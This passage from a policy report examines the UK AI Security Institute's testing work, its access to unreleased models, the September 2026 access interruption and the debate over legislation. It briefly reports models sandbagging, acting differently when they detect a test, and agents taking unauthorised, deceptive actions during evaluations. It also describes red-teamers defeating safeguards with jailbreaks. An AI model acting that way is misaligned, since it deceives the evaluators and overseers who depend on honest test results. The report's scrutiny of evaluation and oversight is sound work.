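AISI's own experiments support the objection. When staff improved the scaffold around one model without changing the model itself, the model's success rate on a set of cyber tasks rose by almost ten percentage points. The earlier score had therefore understated its ability.

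A model might also do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI found that models could do this when told to. It then searched more than 2,700 transcripts of past tests and found no model that reasoned openly about underperforming, but in a few cases models detected they were being tested and acted differently. AISI acknowledged that its monitor could have missed more subtle sandbagging.

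AISI responds that it never offers its results as proof of safety. In 2024 it described its evaluations as "not comprehensive assessments" and its role as a "secondary check". It publishes only some results and keeps details of its methods confidential so that nobody can manipulate the tests. This is reasonable, but it means a worrying result from the Institute deserves more weight than a reassuring one. It also means outsiders cannot repeat most of the tests, which makes separate studies such as the one by Lyptus Research more valuable.

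Testing AI agents can itself be risky. *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker, August 2026) reported that agents in a UK safety evaluation had taken unauthorised actions online.

### Inspect and the aim of a world standard

Inspect, AISI's testing software, is the best evidence that the Institute has helped to set a world standard. AISI released it in May 2024 as free, open-source software. A tester supplies a set of tasks, a method for the model to attempt them and a rule for scoring the results. Inspect runs the test and records what the model did. AISI later added Inspect Cyber, a framework for building tests of hacking agents.

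Other influential evaluators have adopted Inspect. METR decided to replace its own system, Vivaria, with Inspect, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, uses it to run benchmarks. Sharing software makes it easier for these groups to exchange tests and check one another's work.

However, Inspect standardises only how people run a test. Two organisations can use it and still choose different tasks, give the model different amounts of computing power and disagree about which score is dangerous. AISI acknowledged in February 2024 that the field had "virtually no established standards of best practice", and it has kept its most sensitive tests private. So the Institute has helped to set a standard for tools, a narrower achievement than the one Hogarth described.

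### Isambard-AI and computing power

In October 2023 Hogarth wrote that investments such as Isambard-AI "fundamentally change the kind of projects" his team could take on.

The University of Bristol expected to open the supercomputer in summer 2024. A first part with 168 Nvidia GH200 chips began running that year. The full machine, with 5,448 chips and a budget of £225 million, launched in July 2025, about a year late and 21 months after Hogarth's report.

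Funding for other public computing was less secure. In May 2024 Hogarth cited a government investment of £1.5 billion in AI computing. In August the new Labour government shelved £1.3 billion of its predecessor's plans, saying they were unfunded. The cuts were £800 million for a supercomputer in Edinburgh and £500 million for the AI Research Resource, the national network that includes Isambard-AI, though Isambard-AI itself went ahead. Ministers reversed course in June 2025, promising up to £750 million for Edinburgh and about £1 billion to expand public AI computing twentyfold by 2030.

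Isambard-AI is large for a public machine, but it does not meet Hogarth's aim of giving the Institute the same resources as a leading company. The Institute shares it with researchers from across the UK, and in 2024 Elon Musk's xAI was already using a cluster of 100,000 chips.

The Institute also does not need a supercomputer for much of its testing, since closed models run on computers that their developers control. It needs computing power mainly to run open-weight models, retrain them or study their internal workings. For the Trends Report, AISI trained open models to be more persuasive and found that this training had more effect than making the models larger. For its July 2026 comparison, AISI ran GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro without using their developers' own services, but did not name the computers it used. It is therefore unclear how much Isambard-AI has contributed to the Institute's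 research.

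## Access to unreleased models and influence on policy, 2023 to 2026

Three years after the companies' first pledge, UK law still does not require any developer to give the Institute an unreleased model. In 2026 the Institute's access turned out to depend on the White House as well as the companies' goodwill.

### From the pledge to the first tests

Sunak announced the pledge in a speech at London Tech Week on 12 June 2023, before Hogarth's reports. He said that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had committed to give the government "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes. Under that wording, a company could keep the pledge by giving priority access to a model that was already on sale. The wording then changed several times in eight months.

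| Date | Who | Position on access |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Sunak | Three companies have committed to "early or priority access" |
| September 2023 | Hogarth | The companies "have already committed" to deep access |
| October 2023 | Hogarth | The Taskforce has been working since June "to secure" access |
| November 2023 | Governments and companies at Bletchley | Governments should have a role in testing models before and after release |
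| February 2024 | The Institute | Testing before release has begun |

The Bletchley agreement of 2 November brought in more companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. They and a group of governments agreed to work together on testing the next generation of models, especially for risks to national security and society. The agreement was a statement of intent with no legal force. It did not commit any company to submit a particular model, and it set no minimum testing time and no penalty for releasing a model untested.

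Those gaps soon caused friction. In February 2024 the Financial Times reported that the companies wanted to know what the Institute's tests involved, how long they would take and what would happen if the testers found a problem. The government replied that testing was already under way and that it expected developers to deal with any risks before launch.

In April 2024 Politico reported that most of the leading companies had still not let the Institute test their models before release, the exception being Google DeepMind, which had given it some form of early access. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that pre-deployment testing was a nice idea but very difficult to implement. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, objected that companies could not jump through hoops in every country and that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute.

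Politico's report shows that Hogarth's "already committed" described an intention that most of the companies had not acted on seven months later. The Institute's statement that testing had begun is consistent with the report, since early access from one company would be enough to make it true.

### What the testers received

Access to unreleased models improved in the summer of 2024. That June, Anthropic announced that it had given the Institute Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, and that the Institute had shared its test results with the US AI Safety Institute.

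The two institutes then jointly tested an upgraded version of the model and gave Anthropic their findings before it was released in October. They examined its abilities in biology, cybersecurity and software development, as well as its safeguards. They had limited time and warned that their results were preliminary. They found that publicly known jailbreaks could get around the safeguards, but their published account did not describe any changes Anthropic made in response. The institutes tested OpenAI's o1 in a similar way before its release in December.

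OpenAI gave the Institute much deeper access in 2025. From May, the Institute's staff tried to defeat the safeguards against biological misuse that OpenAI was preparing for ChatGPT Agent (released in July) and GPT-5 (released in August). OpenAI says it gave the testers unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models that would not refuse harmful requests, and some of its internal policy guidance. They could also read the reasoning of the AI monitor that checked conversations for danger. They sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses, and the company responded with engineering fixes, changes to its policy enforcement and extra training for its filters.

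The access OpenAI gave the testers comes closest to what Hogarth meant by "deep" access. They could see why an attack worked, and they had months to try new attacks while OpenAI repaired the system. Anthropic gave the Institute similar access to prototype safeguards that year, and restructured its defences after the testers found a universal jailbreak.

In both cases the evidence of what changed comes from the developer, which has an interest in showing that it listens. The government also has an interest in showing that the Institute is useful. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing the department's annual report, write that pre-deployment evaluations have identified dozens of vulnerabilities, but this figure does not show how many the companies fixed.

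By 2026 the government was calling the Institute one of the only labs in the world to have engaged with all the frontier companies before they deployed their models. It made the claim in a parliamentary reply recorded by Westminster Brief, and gave Anthropic's Mythos model as an example. "Engaged with" could cover anything from a conversation to months of testing, but the Institute's access had grown considerably since the single exception of April 2024.

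### The interruption of September 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving the Institute access. Anthropic said the model was available only to a set of American organisations and that it was working with the US government to extend access to other partners. The Institute therefore could not test the model before its launch or use it as an ordinary customer afterwards.

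On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from the Institute until the US government had reviewed them. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) noted that Politico had relied on a senior administration official and one other person familiar with the matter. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

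The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the President on cybersecurity. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that the administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. The concern is plausible for models that can find weaknesses in software, since every additional organisation with early access could leak or misuse them. But the official also told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". That is hard to reconcile with the British government's statement that the Institute had worked with Anthropic on Mythos before its deployment. Either the policy was newer than the official suggested, or the White House had made exceptions.

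*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (Kelly, 2026) describes this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. Neither company explained its decision to reporters. The Institute could still examine the 22 September models once they were on sale, but any weakness it found would be reported too late for the developer to delay the release. Public versions also come with their safeguards switched on, which makes it harder to measure what a model can do without them.

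On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the White House had withdrawn the request, so American developers could again give Britain early access without defying the President. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) described the change as part of a softer American stance on international AI safety. Two days earlier, Trump's new AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents involving their models.

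The disruption to access lasted longer than the 17 days Cavanaugh and Camilleri give. Their figure is the time between the two newspaper reports, and Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 before the first one. The reversal permitted the companies to share their models but did not require them to. At least one company, OpenAI, resumed deep access. When the Institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra later that autumn, it could switch off the model's cyber safeguards, which ordinary customers cannot do.

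### Whether to make access a legal duty

Labour's 2024 manifesto proposed binding regulation for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, said he would turn the voluntary testing agreements into law and make the Institute an arm's-length body, with more independence from ministers. In 2026 the UK still had no law on frontier AI safety.

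The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, chaired by the Labour MP Liam Byrne, listed ten gaps in the UK's arrangements in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which the House of Commons published on 18 November. The second is the lack of statutory powers for model access. Others concern independent checks on companies' safety claims, evidence of safety before release, mandatory incident reporting and the power to restrict or halt a model's deployment.

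The committee praised the Institute's work and credited it to voluntary cooperation and talented staff, both of which it wanted to protect. But it found that, under a voluntary system, companies can still withhold a new model until its launch, keep incidents to themselves, or do nothing when the Institute disagrees with them about a model's safety. Even with better access, the Institute could not stop a developer from releasing a model in which it had found a serious danger, though it could publish its findings or warn ministers.

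The power to stop a release need not belong to the Institute, whose founders ruled out a regulatory role in 2023. Keeping the two jobs apart also makes practical sense, because a company is more likely to show its unfinished safeguards to researchers who will help repair them than to officials who may use the results against it. A separate regulator could demand evidence and enforce decisions while the Institute continued to advise and test. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found in September that no single body coordinates AI regulation in the UK. The committee's main concern was harm from systems already in use, such as discrimination and loss of privacy, and it wanted developers to take more responsibility for preventing it.

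Ministers' main objection to a law is that the UK could lose the access it already has. On 6 December the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that the challenge would be if Britain legislated and "lost access to the frontier models" as a result. He opposed a legal requirement for independent testing before release and said that no country could pass such a law on its own (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*). The Guardian reported that officials also feared a new regulator could end the Institute's early access to American models. Reynolds said that it was "not as easy" as passing a law and seeing the risks disappear (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*).

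Byrne answers that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Both sides accept that most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, beyond the reach of British law, but they disagree about how much the British market is worth to those developers. A law would strengthen the Institute if companies would rather submit their models for testing than lose British customers. But if they would rather launch late in the UK or not at all, British businesses would go without their products, and the Institute might lose access to the models too.

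The EU offers a partial test of this. Its AI Act lets the European Commission request access to general-purpose models on the European market to evaluate them, and American companies still sell there. But the EU is a far larger market than the UK, and companies can more easily accept a power over models on sale than a duty to hand over unreleased ones.

The September interruption partly supports each side. It weakens the claim that voluntary cooperation protects access, because the UK lost access without having passed any law. But a British access law would not have removed the White House's objection. Anthropic and OpenAI would have had to choose between their own government's wishes and a foreign government's requirements, and might well have delayed their British launches until the Americans had finished. A law would be more useful against a company that was reluctant to share than against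 one whose government had asked it not to.

The government's public position hardened over the autumn. On 23 September Narayan (2026), the AI minister, wrote to Byrne that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Around the time of Labour's conference a few days later, he said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that the UK had in effect already banned superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, because copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, called this an overstatement in Breese (2026), *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*. A developer that trains on unlicensed material in the UK risks a lawsuit from the material's owners, he said, which is different from a ban on training. Even a real ban would not affect models trained in California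 and sold in Britain.

In the week before Reynolds's interview, Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, the UK's foreign intelligence service, called for testing before release to become the norm. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the Institute to prepare for losing early access again by doing more research that does not depend on it, such as ways to verify what AI developers are doing and to trace the actions of AI agents. They think it could be an honest broker between countries because it belongs to neither AI superpower. Such work would make the Institute less vulnerable to another interruption, but would not replace the chance to find a dangerous flaw before a model is released.

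### The letter to the Prime Minister

The Institute's influence on ministers was clearest on 30 November 2026, when the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, appeared before the Liaison Committee, the senior MPs who question him on government policy. He read out parts of a four-page letter that the Institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, had sent him the day before. They wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They believed that, without a change of direction, AI might improve more quickly than people's "ability to oversee and control" it.

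The directors were "highly uncertain" about that conclusion and about the prospect of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems would develop their own, stronger successors without people taking part. They stated more firmly that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable evidence these would be adequate for much more capable systems.

Some of the urgency in the news coverage came from Burnham. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) attributed to the letter the words that recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". In the transcript published by Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, the Prime Minister says this himself, between two quotations.

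Burnham then set out four principles for an international agreement, which he hopes to reach during the UK's presidency of the G20 group of major economies in 2027:

- **Control:** AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
- **Transparency:** Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
- **Independent verification:** Outside experts can check whether developers are managing the risks.
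- **AI for good:** Developers build AI for public benefit and keep it out of the hands of bad actors.

The third principle is close to the independent assessment of new models that Hogarth called "critical" in October 2023. Burnham suggested that the experts might even be "embedded within the AI labs". This would give them stronger access than occasional tests, because they could watch how a company trains a model and uses it internally before the company has a product to submit.

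The letter was one of several influences on this policy. Burnham had promised in September to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda, and he had taken advice for some time before the letter arrived. He attributed his intervention to the Institute, conversations with other leaders and the AI companies, some of which had told him they were worried too. A recent cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which he thought AI had assisted, added to the pressure. Byrne pointed out that the principles echoed many of his committee's recommendations.

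Still, Burnham relied on the Institute for the technical judgement behind his warning. He called it "a global asset" and credited Sunak with creating it. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) also tasks the Institute with publishing details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Burnham offered the Institute's expertise to other governments.

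The companies still take part voluntarily. Burnham asked them to be transparent and offered them independent evaluations by the Institute. Byrne asked whether they would cooperate, since Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Burnham replied that the leading companies had told him intervention was needed. Six days later, Reynolds rejected a legal duty for companies to allow outside testing of their models before release.
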